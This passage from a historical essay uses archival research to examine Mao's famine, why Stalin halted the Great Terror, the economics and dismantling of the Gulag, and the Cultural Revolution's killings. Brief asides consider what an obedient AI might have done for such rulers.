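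But China had no free press in 1954 either, and Beijing still sent grain to flooded Hubei. A government can get the information it needs from its own officials if they have no reason to fear telling the truth. More information might not have been enough in 1959 anyway. Mao already knew in the spring that millions were at risk, and that summer he punished the minister who criticised his policies.

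Sen's argument about political accountability therefore matters more here than his argument about warning. No voter or opposition party could punish Mao for continuing. China had neither a free press nor free elections, so we can't learn from its famine whether a free press alone would have been enough.

Better information could still have shortened the famine. The state collected most of its grain around November, and deaths peaked in the first months of 1960. If Mao had received a true count of the 1959 harvest and reacted as he did to the Xinyang report, he could have prevented many of the 10 million deaths of 1960. An obedient AI could have given him that count within days. But as with the hidden deaths in the Gulag, accurate information would have helped only if the ruler wanted to save people.

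## Police and party archives: why Stalin halted the Great Terror in 1938

Mao may not have known how many people were starving in the winter of 1959, but Stalin had a much better idea of how many people he was killing in 1937 and 1938. Regional police chiefs had to report results every five days. In his biography *Stalin*, Oleg Khlevniuk counts some 15,000 police reports and requests that reached Stalin between January 1937 and August 1938, or about 25 a day. Nikolai Yezhov, the head of the NKVD, spent about 850 hours in Stalin's office during those two years. Stalin's reason for ending the Great Terror therefore can't have been that he had only just found out about it.

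### How the mass operations worked

On 2 July 1937 Stalin told regional party and police chiefs to register the former kulaks (richer peasants) and criminals who had returned from exile. They had five days to report how many they wanted to shoot and how many to imprison. Marc Jansen and Nikita Petrov describe what followed in *The Great Terror*, a chapter of their Yezhov biography *Stalin's Loyal Executioner* (Hoover Institution). Nikita Khrushchev, then Moscow's party leader, reported 41,305 people, including 8,500 to be shot. Yezhov and his deputy adjusted the regional figures and put them into Order 00447, which the Politburo, the party's top committee, approved at the end of July. The order set quotas of 75,950 people to shoot and 193,000 to imprison, and added priests, former tsarist officials, members of banned parties and existing camp prisoners to the targets.

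Each case went to a troika, a three-man tribunal, usually the regional NKVD chief, the local party secretary and a prosecutor. The accused did not attend, had no lawyer and could not appeal. The main evidence was often a confession obtained by torture. A policeman from Tyumen in Siberia later testified that he sometimes presented 50 or 60 cases to the troika in an hour. The economist Paul Gregory notes in *The Great Terror*, another Hoover Institution chapter, that the Leningrad troika sentenced 658 people to death on one day in October 1937.

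Yezhov planned to finish in four months, which Gregory calculates meant 883 executions per working day. Regional chiefs weren't supposed to exceed their quotas without permission, but Moscow encouraged them to ask for more. Yezhov told the new police chief in Smolensk that it was better to go too far than not far enough. Omsk began with a quota of 1,000 executions, and by 10 December its troika had sentenced 11,050 people to death. By November 1938 the troikas had sentenced 767,397 people under the order, 386,798 of them to death, which was five times the original quota for executions.

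Paperwork slowed the operations against national minorities. Regional police sent albums to Moscow with a few lines on each prisoner, and Yezhov or his deputy had to approve the sentences together with the chief prosecutor. Officials in Moscow often got through 600 to 2,000 cases in an evening and still fell months behind. Nearly three in four people sentenced in these operations were condemned to death, compared with half under Order 00447.

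### How many people the police shot

Jansen and Petrov give an NKVD breakdown of 668,305 death sentences up to 1 November 1938. Order 00447 accounts for 58% of them, the national operations for 35%, and ordinary and military courts for 7%. Gregory writes that the NKVD shot 681,000 people under Order 00447, which overstates the order's toll by almost 300,000. That figure is roughly the recorded total for all political death sentences in 1937 and 1938.

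The true toll may be somewhat higher. The Dmitriev Affair's web page *The Great Terror, 1937-1938*, which combines the historian Nicolas Werth's account with newer figures from two researchers, gives 443,220 executions under Order 00447. Adding about 247,000 for the national operations and 45,000 for the courts would bring the total to about 735,000.

Published averages range from about 1,400 executions a day in Gregory's *Russia's re-Stalinization* to Werth's 1,700. They differ mainly because Werth starts from a total of 800,000. Even the lowest average is well above the rate Yezhov had planned.

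### How the killing stopped

The police were still killing people very quickly in the final weeks. On 15 September 1938 the Politburo handed the backlog from the national operations to special regional troikas and gave them two months to clear it. *Stalin's Terror* (McLoughlin and McDermott, eds., 2003) reports that these troikas sentenced 105,032 people, 72,254 of them to death, or almost 1,200 death sentences a day. But the Politburo was already preparing to stop. The special troikas could judge only people arrested before 1 August, and later cases had to go to the courts.

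On 8 October the Politburo gave a commission ten days to write new rules on arrests and investigations. Yezhov chaired it and so helped write the rules that ended his own operations. The commission took more than a month. Jansen and Petrov explain in *Fall*, a later chapter of their biography, that the police had to finish the operations before Stalin could end them.

On 15 November, just as the special troikas' two months ran out, Stalin's government and the party leadership ordered all troikas to stop hearing cases. Two days later they abolished the troikas, ended the mass operations and put arrests under prosecutors' control. In their resolution, they approved of what the operations had achieved but blamed enemies inside the NKVD for arresting innocent people. They also said the purge of spies and saboteurs was unfinished.

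Stalin and other leaders attacked Yezhov at a meeting on 19 November for letting supposed spies into the police. He resigned on the night of 23 November. His deputy, Lavrenty Beria, replaced him on 25 November and the next day ordered the police to end the mass operations immediately.

In Crimea, the police shot another 770 people on 28 and 29 November. The regional NKVD chief, L. T. Yakushev-Babkin, took part in shooting 553 of them himself. The NKVD arrested him in December for continuing the operations after the troikas had ended. Jansen and Petrov think he was one of several regional chiefs who had not understood how much the policy had changed. These 770 people might have lived if their killers had stopped when the order came, as an obedient machine would have.

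### Why Stalin stopped

Jansen and Petrov conclude that Stalin decided when the mass operations began and ended. In *La Grande Terreur*, a review of a book by Werth, Ducoulombier (2009) likewise says that the Terror ended as it had begun, with a secret order from Stalin and his closest aides. There is no good evidence that the army, the police or other party leaders forced him to stop. Chechen and Ingush rebels carried out 98 armed raids in 1938, but the local party secretary responded by asking for a special troika to deal with them.

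The operations would not have ended soon on their own. Interrogators tortured prisoners into naming other people, whom the police then arrested. Khlevniuk thinks this could have continued until there were hardly any potential victims left, and that it stopped only because Stalin had full control of the police and the party. But his control doesn't explain why he stopped the operations in November 1938.

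Stalin may have thought the operations had achieved their purpose. Khlevniuk argues that he launched them because he feared that internal enemies would help foreign powers in a war. Decades later, Stalin's colleague Vyacheslav Molotov still claimed that the killings of 1937 had saved the country from such traitors. In March 1939 Stalin credited the repressions with the smooth running of recent elections. But he had called the purge incomplete in his own resolution, and the danger of war had grown. At the end of September 1938 Britain and France had agreed at Munich to let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, which made Stalin more afraid that they were turning Germany against him. The Politburo had also approved almost 90,000 more arrests and executions under Order 00447 between February and August.

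The damage to the country gave Stalin another reason to stop. Industrial growth had slowed, engineers were afraid to suggest improvements, and the army had to take back officers it had dismissed. Complaints to prosecutors rose from 13,000 in January 1937 to 120,000 in February and March 1938. Party secretaries complained too. On 23 October 1938 the party secretary in Stalingrad wrote to Stalin that the police were beating prisoners and making them stand through interrogations lasting days.

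In his chapter of *Stalin's Terror*, Khlevniuk suggests that Stalin may have wanted to placate local party leaders like this one, many of whom he had recently promoted. But the letter from Stalingrad arrived two weeks after the Politburo set up the commission. Stalin had also begun to protect the party much earlier. The party expelled 97,000 members in the second half of 1937 but only 37,000 in the first seven months of 1938. If the party had been his main concern, he would have had little reason to let the police keep shooting peasants and Poles until November.

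The prisons were full as well. *Decline*, another chapter of Jansen and Petrov's biography, says that by July 1938 Stalin was probably unhappy with the overcrowding and the slow investigations. But overcrowding could also lead the police to kill more people. When the camps refused to take prisoners who were too disabled to work, the Moscow troika reviewed their cases in February and March 1938 and had 163 of them shot. *Stalinist Perpetrators on Trial* (Heisey, 2018), a review of the historian Lynne Viola's book of that name, quotes Yezhov's reply to an official in Ukraine who had asked about elderly and disabled prisoners: "Take them all to the woods and shoot them."

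The slow paperwork probably saved some lives. Khlevniuk writes that the police released very few ordinary victims of the mass operations, and that most of those released had been in prison only since the second half of 1938. Prisoners whose cases were still waiting when the troikas closed had at least a chance of getting out. An AI that could process every album in seconds would have left no backlog, so those prisoners might have been dead by November.

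Stalin also had reasons to distrust Yezhov. On 13 June 1938 Genrikh Liushkov, the NKVD chief in the Soviet Far East, walked across the border into Manchuria because he expected to be arrested. He told the Japanese what he knew about Soviet forces. Yezhov had been hiding testimony against Liushkov and was terrified that Stalin would find out. He had also been placing his own policemen in important party and government posts, which Stalin could easily have seen as an attempt to seize power.

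All this helps explain why Yezhov fell, but it doesn't explain very well why the killing stopped. After Liushkov fled, the Politburo sent Yezhov's deputy to the Far East to carry out mass arrests, and the operations continued for another five months. Stalin had also changed police chiefs before without reducing the violence. In 1936 he replaced Genrikh Yagoda with Yezhov because he thought Yagoda was too slow to root out enemies, and the mass operations followed.

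Stalin seems to have decided to wind down the operations in August or September. In August he made Beria Yezhov's deputy against Yezhov's wishes, and in September the Politburo set the two-month limit. The backlog and Stalin's distrust of Yezhov were serious problems by then and probably influenced him, but neither forced him to stop. The Politburo had already extended the deadline for the Polish operation four times, and Stalin could have extended the operations again and put Beria in charge of them.

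### The trials of the policemen

After the halt, Stalin blamed the police. The NKVD arrested Yezhov on 10 April 1939 and executed him the following February. Gregory reports that the authorities arrested only 937 NKVD employees as the search for scapegoats began in November 1938. Viola's book is about the secret trials of local policemen.

In an article for OUPblog, Viola argues that the trials let Stalin blame a few "bad apples" for what he had ordered. They also let him present the Communist Party as the main victim, although most of the people the police killed or imprisoned were neither Communists nor members of any elite. Jansen and Petrov put party members at less than a tenth of the victims, not counting people the party had expelled before 1937.

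Stalin did not want to punish every policeman involved in the terror. On 10 January 1939 he told party and police offices that the party leadership had permitted torture since 1937, and that interrogators should still use it in exceptional cases. Viola thinks he wrote this to keep the trials of policemen from destroying the NKVD. Khlevniuk notes that the message protected most of the accused policemen, because torture was often the only charge against them. Many policemen who had taken part in the killings kept their jobs and were later promoted.

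A ruler who used obedient machines could not blame them so easily. People would know the machines had followed his orders, unless he persuaded them that the machines had malfunctioned.

### What the archives leave out

Historians have found no document in which Stalin gives his real reasons for halting the Terror, though they have the quotas, the tribunals' records and the log of visitors to his office. His papers in the Presidential Archive were still closed when Jansen and Petrov wrote, and he may have given some instructions only orally. Most of the evidence about Yezhov's last months in charge comes from policemen under arrest, and Beria's interrogators beat prisoners to get testimony against Yezhov.

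Even some basic facts about the halt remain unexplained. The last mass executions at Butovo, a police shooting ground near Moscow, took place on 19 October, four weeks before the order to stop. McLoughlin writes that the reason they ended early is a matter for speculation. Litvin (2017) reports in *1937 in the history of Russia* that Russia has increasingly restricted access to its archives, so new documents may be hard to get.

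The Great Terror therefore stopped because Stalin chose to stop it. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence could still end the killing this way, because it would stop when told to. But we don't know why Stalin gave that order, so we can't say what would make another ruler give it. Stalin could also have resumed the Terror, since he kept the secret police and the camps and went on having people arrested until he died.

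## Camp records: forced labour and the closing of the Gulag

Stalin ended the mass shootings in 1938 but kept the camps, which held about 2.5 million people when he died. The state needed prisoners alive to work, which might have limited how cruelly it treated them. The Gulag's own records let historians check how much it did. *The Economics of Forced Labor* (2003), edited by Paul Gregory and Valery Lazarev, collects much of this research.

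### What the camps produced and what they cost

Gregory explains in *An Introduction to the Economics of the Gulag* that prisoners were only about 2% of Soviet workers but about a fifth of construction workers in 1940 and 1951. They also came to mine nearly all the country's gold and diamonds. Many worked in the far north and east, where free workers would have wanted very high pay.

Much of what prisoners built was of little use. More than 100,000 prisoners at a time dug the White Sea–Baltic Canal in two years, but it was too shallow for large ships. Khlevniuk, in *The Economy of the OGPU, NKVD and MVD of the USSR, 1930-1953*, reports that it ran at 44% of its capacity in 1940 and 20% in 1950. By 1938 the state had begun and then suspended about 5,000 km of railway, more than it added to the whole network between 1933 and 1939. Prisoners had built a good part of these suspended lines. Khlevniuk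 argues that officials approved such projects without serious calculations because prison labour was plentiful and seemed cheap.

Prisoners' labour cost more than it seemed to. In 1939 the government priced gold from the camps of Kolyma, in the far north-east, at 6.9 rubles a gram, while gold from civilian mines cost 15 to 17 rubles. But Khlevniuk points out in *The Economy of the Gulag* that Kolyma's bosses were using up the richest ground first. A cubic metre of sand yielded 19 to 27 grams in the late 1930s and only about 7 grams in 1946–47. According to Barnes's *All for the Front, All for Victory!*, the head of the Gulag recognised in 1941 that a typical prisoner produced half as much as a free worker. The camps also had to pay for guards, and by 1953 there was one for every ten prisoners.

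Some historians think the Soviet Union could not have industrialised so fast without forced labour. Khlevniuk replies that even in 1950 forced labour made up only about 7% of the labour in industry, construction and transport, and that many of the projects weren't worth building. His argument is convincing for the canals and railways but less so for metals. The 1941 plan relied on the NKVD for more than half the country's nickel, and Robert Conquest, in his *Foreword* to Gregory and Lazarev's volume, accepts that the Kolyma gold mines made a profit. Overall, though, the camps probably cost the state more than they earned.

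### Food for work

Camp bosses tied food to output. A prisoner who met the quota might get 800 grams of bread a day, while one who fell short might get only 500 or even 200. Marx had argued that slavery is unprofitable because slaves gain nothing by working harder, and the ration system was supposed to give prisoners a reason to do so. But prisoners who missed the quota ate less, grew weaker and missed it again. Even the full ration was often too small for heavy work.

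Many prisoners survived by faking their work results, a practice they called *tufta* or *tukhta*. Welsh (2023) interprets it as resistance to the way the camps measured work. Bosses often went along with it because they had their own plans to fulfil. This dishonesty limited the harm. An obedient machine that measured every pile of logs would have cut the rations of everyone who had fallen short.

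Gulag officials knew that other rewards worked better than food. The most effective was the "work-day credit", which shortened a prisoner's sentence in return for good work. Lavrenty Beria abolished these credits in 1939, which kept good workers in the camps longer. But by September 1950 the credits were back in camps that held more than a quarter of all prisoners. That year the government also introduced wages in most camps.

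### Did the need for labour keep prisoners alive?

The historians Borodkin and Ertz found that Norilsk, a nickel-mining camp in the Arctic, had a considerably lower death rate than the Gulag average, even during the war, though it should have been one of the deadliest camps. Part of the difference arose because the Gulag sent fit prisoners to important mines like Norilsk and left many of the old and sick in farming camps.

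During the war the state badly needed workers, but this need did little to protect prisoners. One in four died in 1942 and more than one in five in 1943. Food was short everywhere, and Barnes notes that prisoners were the state's lowest priority. By the second half of 1945, after the deaths and the releases to the army, the NKVD estimated that its enterprises were 750,000 workers short.

In 1943 the government introduced an even harsher form of hard labour, *katorga*, as an alternative to execution. These prisoners did the worst jobs, such as mining uranium, partly to protect the health of other prisoners. In less than two years almost half of them had become invalids. The Gulag responded in a draft order of April 1945 by asking for at least 60,000 more *katorga* prisoners.

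The need for labour therefore protected prisoners poorly, because replacing them was usually easier than keeping them healthy.

### Did it lead to more arrests?

A state that needs prisoners' labour also has a reason to arrest more people. Civilian ministries asked for prisoners so often that in July 1940 Stalin called the practice "a disgrace". In 1950 they claimed that the Gulag owed them 125,000 prisoners. The request for more *katorga* prisoners is the most direct evidence that camp officials wanted new victims, though courts could have met it partly by sentencing people already under arrest more harshly.

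But Khlevniuk found no document from before, during or after the Great Terror in which police leaders proposed more arrests to make up for a shortage of prisoners. The planners also repeatedly underestimated how many prisoners they would get. In 1929 they designed the new camps for up to 50,000 people, and by January 1930 the camps held almost 180,000. During the Terror, the police shot many skilled and able-bodied men whom the camps needed.

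There is better evidence that arrests led to projects than the reverse. Khlevniuk doubts that the government would have built the White Sea Canal if the police had not just arrested huge numbers of peasants and needed work for them. Once ministries relied on prisoners, they had little reason to object to further arrests, but there is no good evidence that their demand for labour caused the largest waves of arrests.

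Prisoners could be in even more danger when there was no work for them. Khlevniuk thinks an important reason the police executed so many people in 1937 and 1938 was that the camps could not use all the new arrivals.

### Fear of the camps as labour discipline

The camps could have been useful to Stalin even if the prisoners had produced nothing. *In the shadow of the Gulag* (Miller and Smith, 2015) models the camps as a threat that let the state pay free workers less.

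In the simplest version of the model, a free worker earns a wage *w* and puts in effort that costs him *e*. If he slacks, he saves *e*, but the state catches slackers at a rate of *q* per year and sends them to a camp for life. A year in the camp is worth *g* to him, which is his food and other consumption minus the burden of hard labour, so *g* is negative in a bad camp. He discounts the future at a rate of *r* per year. The lowest wage at which he won't slack is:

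*w* = *e* + *g* + *re*/*q*

Suppose that effort costs 10, *r* is 10% and *q* is 20%. If *g* is zero, the state must pay a wage of 15. If it makes the camps harsher, so that *g* falls to −5, it can pay 10, which saves 5 on every free worker. There were far more free workers than prisoners.

Better surveillance has a similar effect. If the state caught slackers five times as fast, it could cut the wage from 15 to 11 without making the camps worse. A ruler with an AI that watched every worker would therefore have less economic reason to run terrible camps, though he might still want them for other reasons.

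The model can explain why a dictator would want harsh camps, but not why Stalin put so many people in them. If the threat of the camps worked perfectly, the state would have no slackers to imprison. Arresting people at random makes the threat less effective, because a worker who may end up in a camp anyway has less to lose by slacking. Miller and Smith conclude that Stalin imprisoned so many people for political reasons, because he felt insecure.

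They don't test whether fear of the camps made free workers work harder. They write that half the prisoners in 1950 had been convicted under a law on labour discipline, but that share looks much too high. Of the 1.8 million less dangerous prisoners the MVD listed in 1951, 63% were thieves, and the list had no separate category for labour offences.

### The plans to empty the camps

The MVD drew up that list because some of its officials wanted to move most prisoners out of the camps. Tikhonov's *The End of the Gulag* describes two such plans from the archives. In 1949 a deputy minister, V. V. Chernyshev, proposed testing this in the Pechora region of northern Russia. After five years in a camp, prisoners would become exiles who had to work in the local coalfield but could build houses and send for their families. The head of the Gulag signed a draft resolution for the government, but the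 plan was not carried out.

In June 1951 another deputy minister, S. S. Mamulov, proposed doing this across the country. About 1.8 million people, some 70% of all prisoners in camps and colonies, would become exiles. They would still have to work on the MVD's projects, for lower wages than free workers, while the most dangerous prisoners stayed in the camps under better guard. The state would save the 8 billion rubles a year it spent on supporting prisoners. Mamulov wanted to save money and prevent escapes, and Tikhonov found no moral motive in either plan.

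The MVD's leaders rejected the plan at a meeting on 19 June. The head of the Gulag, I. Dolgikh, said it would seriously damage the economy by disrupting all the enterprises and building sites that used prisoners. It would also free many repeat offenders, require heavy investment and mean rewriting the criminal code. The ministry preferred to offer exile to individual prisoners as a reward for hard work. Since the debate took place inside the ministry, Stalin may never have seen the plan.

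### The amnesty of March 1953

Stalin died on 5 March 1953, and Beria took charge of the police and the camps. On 17 March he proposed giving the interior ministry's (MVD's) factories and building sites to civilian ministries. On 21 March he proposed scrapping construction projects estimated to cost 49 billion rubles, almost half of the MVD's total. On 26 March he sent the party leaders a draft amnesty, and the newspapers printed the decree the next day.

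The amnesty freed people with sentences of up to five years. According to *Release of Prisoners from the GULAG*, published by Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, it also covered people convicted of economic and military crimes, mothers of young children, pregnant women, teenagers, older people and the incurably ill. It excluded most political prisoners. Tikhonov writes that about 1.5 million people, or 60% of all prisoners, left within three months. Barnes gives a lower figure of 1,181,264, almost half of all prisoners.

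Tikhonov thinks Beria used Mamulov's plan, because three weeks was too short a time to prepare such a large release from scratch. The main offences in the 1951 list and the 1953 amnesty are very similar:

| Offence | 1951 list | 1953 amnesty |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of public property | 35% | 33% |
| Theft of personal property | 24% | 24% |
| Official and economic crimes | 7% | 8% |
| Hooliganism | 5% | 7% |
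| Theft under a harsh law of 1932 | 4% | 4% |
| Profiteering | 4% | 5% |
| Total prisoners | 1.8 million | 1.5 million |

The match is weaker evidence than it looks. Both groups came from almost the same prison population, and both left out most political prisoners and violent criminals, so they would have looked alike even if Beria had never seen Mamulov's list. But Mamulov belonged to Beria's inner circle, and the speed of the release suggests that someone had prepared for it. One large difference between the plans was that Mamulov wanted to keep the prisoners working for the MVD in exile, while the amnesty let them go.

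### Why the camps emptied when they did

Barnes writes that only Stalin's death made it conceivable to dismantle the camp system. This is closer to the truth than Tikhonov's conclusion that the amnesty came mainly from the MVD's own interests and that Stalin's death merely provided an excuse. The ministry had the same interests in 1951, when it turned down a much less generous plan.

Stalin's death mattered partly because his successors could cancel his projects. Official propaganda had called the biggest canals and dams "Stalin's construction projects of communism", so officials could hardly have proposed scrapping them while he was alive. The MVD's projects were also far too expensive. Their estimated total cost was 105 billion rubles, and only 13 billion was available to spend in 1953. Once Beria had cut them, Dolgikh's main objection to releasing prisoners no longer applied. Stalin's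 heirs, unlike Stalin in 1937, responded to a surplus of prisoners by releasing them.

Stalin therefore had to die before the camps could empty in 1953, but his successors still had to choose to empty them, and the cost of the camps gave them a strong reason to. If a dictator left an AI in charge, as Clare imagines, there would be no successors free to make that choice.

A mass release doesn't necessarily end a camp system. Stalin freed more than half a million people in 1945 (Alexopoulos 2004, *Amnesty 1945*) and then filled the camps again. Russia also had an old tradition of granting an amnesty when a tsar died. The 1953 release was different because the new leaders did not replace the prisoners they had freed.

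Rivalry among Stalin's heirs may have affected the timing. Beria had an obvious reason to want to look like a reformer. Khrushchev later accused him of releasing criminals to help him seize power. Tikhonov dismisses this accusation because Beria already controlled the secret police. The other leaders arrested Beria that June and later executed him, but they kept dismantling the camps, so the policy didn't depend on Beria winning.

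The major camp revolts began after the amnesty, so they could not have caused it. Political prisoners excluded from the amnesty rebelled at Norilsk and Vorkuta in the summer of 1953, and at Kengir in Kazakhstan in 1954. Many of their leaders were Red Army veterans or nationalists from Ukraine and the Baltic republics. Troops crushed the revolts, using tanks at Kengir, but Barnes writes that the government began to release political prisoners only afterwards. *Dissidents*, an online exhibit from Gulag: Many Days, Many Lives, says the revolts contributed to the decision to shrink the camp system further.

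In an earlier revolt, in January 1942, 125 prisoners at Vorkuta disarmed their guards and seized the telegraph office in a nearby town. Beria responded by ordering tighter security, and by 1944 the share of prisoners working as informers had risen from 1.7% to 8%. Later revolts probably sped up the releases after 1953 because the new leaders already doubted that the camps were worth keeping.

Many political prisoners probably left the camps before Khrushchev's speech against Stalin in February 1956, although *"Arbeit Macht Frei" Soviet Style*, a history of the later debate over the camps, claims that they had to wait until then to be released. The camps held roughly half a million political prisoners when Stalin died, but only 113,000 "counter-revolutionaries" remained in May 1956, according to a KGB memo.

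The KGB, the new secret police, wrote that memo to defend forced labour. The MVD wanted to replace the camps with ordinary prisons, but the KGB's head, Ivan Serov, objected that the prisons were already overcrowded and that hard work was good for prisoners. The government abolished the Gulag's head office in 1959, but *Khrushchev's Gulag* finds that giant camps in remote regions remained an important part of the prison system until at least 1964, partly because the state could pay for the system only through the prisoners' work.

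## County histories: the Cultural Revolution's killings and the army's part in them

Nobody kept a national count of the people whom rebels, soldiers and new local governments killed in thousands of places during China's Cultural Revolution. In the Soviet Union, Stalin's police had counted the people they shot, and the Gulag had counted its prisoners. The best figures for China come from local histories that counties and cities published after Mao's death. The sociologist Andrew Walder and his colleagues spent about two decades collecting these histories, and their results changed the usual view of who did the killing.

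### What the county histories record

Officials compiled local annals under the emperors, and the Communist government revived the practice in the 1980s. A typical county's volume has about 500 pages and includes a dated list of major events. Many also have a section on political campaigns, often with casualty figures from investigations the party carried out soon after Mao died.

The annals leave out a great deal, including most of what happened inside individual schools, factories and villages. Provincial offices told editors how fully to cover the period. Annals from Anhui and Zhejiang averaged only 2,700 words on it, while those from Shaanxi averaged more than 11,300. Tianjin's annals reported 343 deaths and Beijing's 5,807, though the two cities were about the same size.

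Walder and Su (2003), in *The Cultural Revolution in the Countryside*, used 1,520 county annals to estimate that between 750,000 and 1.5 million people died in rural China, that a similar number were permanently injured, and that 36 million were persecuted in some form. They adjusted for the fact that shorter accounts report fewer casualties, and made assumptions about what even the longer ones omitted. Outside observers had first thought that the Cultural Revolution barely touched remote rural areas.

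*Rebellion and Repression in China, 1966–1971* (Walder 2014) extended the work to 2,213 counties and cities, covering nearly all of China except Tibet. Researchers coding the annals entered zero whenever an account gave no number of deaths, even if it described widespread killing. They still counted 232,799 deaths.

To find out how many deaths the annals left out, Walder compared them with fuller sources, mostly internal party reports, for 103 places. The annals reported 63% of the deaths in the 86 places in the southern region of Guangxi, and 27% on average in the other 17.

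Walder also estimated how many deaths the annals would have recorded if all had been equally thorough. He treated the 595 that recorded no deaths as missing data and used the rest to work out how recorded deaths rise with a place's population and the length of its account. This gave just under 240 deaths for an average place, or about 529,000 for the country. The true toll would be about 890,000 if the annals recorded 60% of real deaths, the rate for all 103 places together, and almost 2 million if they recorded 27%. Walder thinks 890,000 is too low and 2 million too high, and he settled on a range of 1.1 to 1.6 million.

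He also estimated that 22 to 30 million people suffered persecution, which could mean prison, a public beating, expulsion from their home or a political charge that followed their family for years. His estimate is lower than the one from 2003, even though his also covers the cities. For each person who died, about 19 others were persecuted and survived.

The top of the range for deaths, 1.6 million, depends heavily on the 17 places outside Guangxi, because Walder got it by applying their death rate to the whole country. Internal reports may have reached researchers mainly from places where the killing was unusually bad, in which case the estimate would be too high. But Walder later found some support for the figure. In Stanford News' *China's Cultural Revolution was a power grab from within the government*, he describes a 1996 Hong Kong magazine article about two secret party investigations.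 The first, in 1982, put the toll at 1.2 million, and a more thorough one in 1987 put it at 1.7 million. The article persuaded Walder that the true number was close to 1.6 million, though a magazine's account of secret reports is not strong evidence.

### From Red Guards to armed factions

The annals also give dates, which Walder (2017) uses in *Rebellion and Repression in China, 1966-1969* to trace how the upheaval spread. Students formed Red Guard groups in August 1966, and by November these were active in 90% of counties and an even larger share of cities. They wrote posters attacking teachers, vandalised temples, and dragged people onto stages for "struggle sessions", where crowds shouted accusations at them and often beat them. In October Mao openly backed the students who had turned on local officials, and in November factory workers began forming rebel groups too.

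On 6 January 1967 rebels overthrew the leaders of Shanghai, with help from Mao's allies in Beijing. On 22 January the national media urged rebels everywhere to do the same. Over the next nine days rebels seized power in 1,023 cities and counties, and by the end of March 78% of China's local governments had fallen.

Students and workers could not have overthrown the county governments alone. The average county had only about 6,500 salaried workers, and many counties had seen little rebel activity before their governments fell. Walder found that the main force in the county towns was the government's own staff, who overthrew their superiors. Disloyal officials often endanger a dictator, but these officials turned on their bosses and not on Mao, who had encouraged them.

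On 28 January the Military Affairs Commission, which ran the army, ordered troops to support the rebels who had seized power. Soldiers usually arrived about a month after a takeover, when rival groups might already be competing to rule. Their orders were to "support the left", but every group claimed to be the left, so local commanders, however obedient, had to choose which one to support.

The fighting then grew much worse. Seven months after the takeovers, the annals record about four times as many rebel clashes and attacks a month as during the takeovers. Walder concludes that the army's arrival split the rebels into factions and turned their disputes into armed battles. Walder and Chu (2020), using 17,319 events from 2,246 annals, also describe conflict escalating despite widespread intervention by troops. It is hard to be sure that the troops caused the escalation, because they went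 almost everywhere and left few places without them for comparison. But the timing fits, since rebel activity fell just after the takeovers and rose again when the soldiers came.

By 1968 clashes were less frequent but deadlier. At that year's peak, the average clash killed almost four times as many people as at the 1967 peak. Some factions had taken weapons from arms factories. Walder suggests that both sides attacked harder as a settlement approached because no neutral force would protect the losers.

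The army finally stopped the fighting that year. It acted on Mao's orders, according to Unger's 2016 lecture *Turmoil at the Grassroots in China's Cultural Revolution*. New local governments called revolutionary committees, which combined army officers, rebel leaders and selected party officials, took over under military control. The share of cities and counties with one rose from 18% at the end of 1967 to more than 90% by November 1968.

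### Who did the killing

Most of the recorded deaths came after the new committees took over. Walder could link 176,226 deaths to particular events:

| Who killed, and how | Recorded deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rebels, in battles between factions | 30,937 | 18% |
| Rebels, in other violence | 6,109 | 3% |
| Authorities, while suppressing rebels | 3,292 | 2% |
| Authorities, in the "Cleansing the Class Ranks" campaign | 96,109 | 55% |
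| Authorities, in two later campaigns | 9,759 | 6% |
| Authorities, in other or unspecified events | 21,218 | 12% |
| Unclear | 8,802 | 5% |

The authorities, meaning local governments, army units and security forces, caused 74% of these deaths, while rebels caused 21%. The authorities were also responsible for more than 90% of the recorded persecution.

Cleansing the Class Ranks was a hunt for hidden enemies that the new committees ran in 1968 and 1969. They targeted defeated rebels and anyone whose class background, political past or foreign ties looked suspicious. Some victims were executed after political trials, while others died under interrogation or killed themselves. Four months after the committees took office, the authorities were still killing more than five times as many people a month as the rebels had at their worst.

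Killing can continue after a disciplined force takes control from mobs. In China, the authorities that ended the disorder went on to do most of the killing, and hardly any of it helped to end the disorder. The annals attribute only 3,292 deaths to the suppression of rebels, though some of the unspecified deaths may belong there too. Most of the rest came in purges, which continued long after the rebels had stopped fighting.

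Walder writes that without the final phase the death toll would probably have been about a quarter of what it was. This may be too optimistic if it means the army should have stayed out in 1968, because the battles were getting deadlier and could have continued. But the authorities could have disarmed the rebels and stopped there.

The exact split of killings between rebels and authorities is uncertain. Official histories blame the "chaos" on rebels, so editors had more reason to play down killings by the authorities. But party investigators, who reviewed the purge victims' cases, may have counted those victims more carefully than people killed in street battles. The annals probably also miss many Red Guard killings in schools and many purge deaths in factories and villages. Still, rebels could have killed as many people as the authorities did only if the annals were three and a half times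 as likely to record a killing by the authorities as one by rebels. In its secret investigations, the party also reportedly attributed only about a quarter of deaths to rebels.

The figures don't show how many people soldiers themselves killed. The army controlled most of the new local governments at first, but civilian officials also took part in the purges. Soldiers in some countries have refused to fire on crowds, but these purges seldom required anyone to face a crowd, because many of the victims died in custody.

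Walder estimates that the Cultural Revolution killed about 2 people in every thousand, compared with 5 to 7 in the Soviet Union's Great Terror. In the Soviet Union, a national secret police killed to quotas from Moscow, while in China local authorities ran the purges, whose severity varied widely. One comparison can't prove that central control made the Terror deadlier, but it gives a reason to doubt that a more obedient organisation would kill less.

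### Guangxi

Walder (2021), in *Anatomy of a Regional Civil War*, notes that Guangxi had by far the highest death toll of any comparable region. Party investigators later compiled 18 volumes on the events there and counted 82,868 deaths, about one person in 300.

Two factions fought over Guangxi from the spring of 1967. The Allied Command supported Wei Guoqing, the region's longtime leader, whom Beijing had put in charge of the military control forces. The regional army command and the county offices that ran the militia backed this faction. The April 22 faction opposed Wei and got only occasional help from army units outside the regional command.

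In other provinces, rival factions joined the same revolutionary committees. Guangxi's leaders shut the April 22 faction out of theirs, according to a review of *Civil War in Guangxi*, Walder's 2023 book. They invented an anti-Communist plot based in Taiwan and told Beijing that the faction was linked to it. Beijing believed them and on 3 July 1968 authorised them to crush the supposed counter-revolutionaries. Most of the deaths in the wave of killings that followed came in August.

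Walder points out in *Civil War in Guangxi* that mass killings in the Guangxi countryside began well before July. The 3 July orders, which China's official histories blame for the massacres, therefore seem only to have sped up the killings.

Many victims had nothing to do with either faction. They came from families that the party had labelled landlords, rich peasants, counter-revolutionaries or "bad elements" around the time it took power, and children inherited these labels. The sociologist Yang Su argues that official talk of class enemies led villagers to kill such neighbours on their own initiative, much as ordinary people joined in the Rwandan genocide. On this view, the killing went far beyond what the authorities expected.

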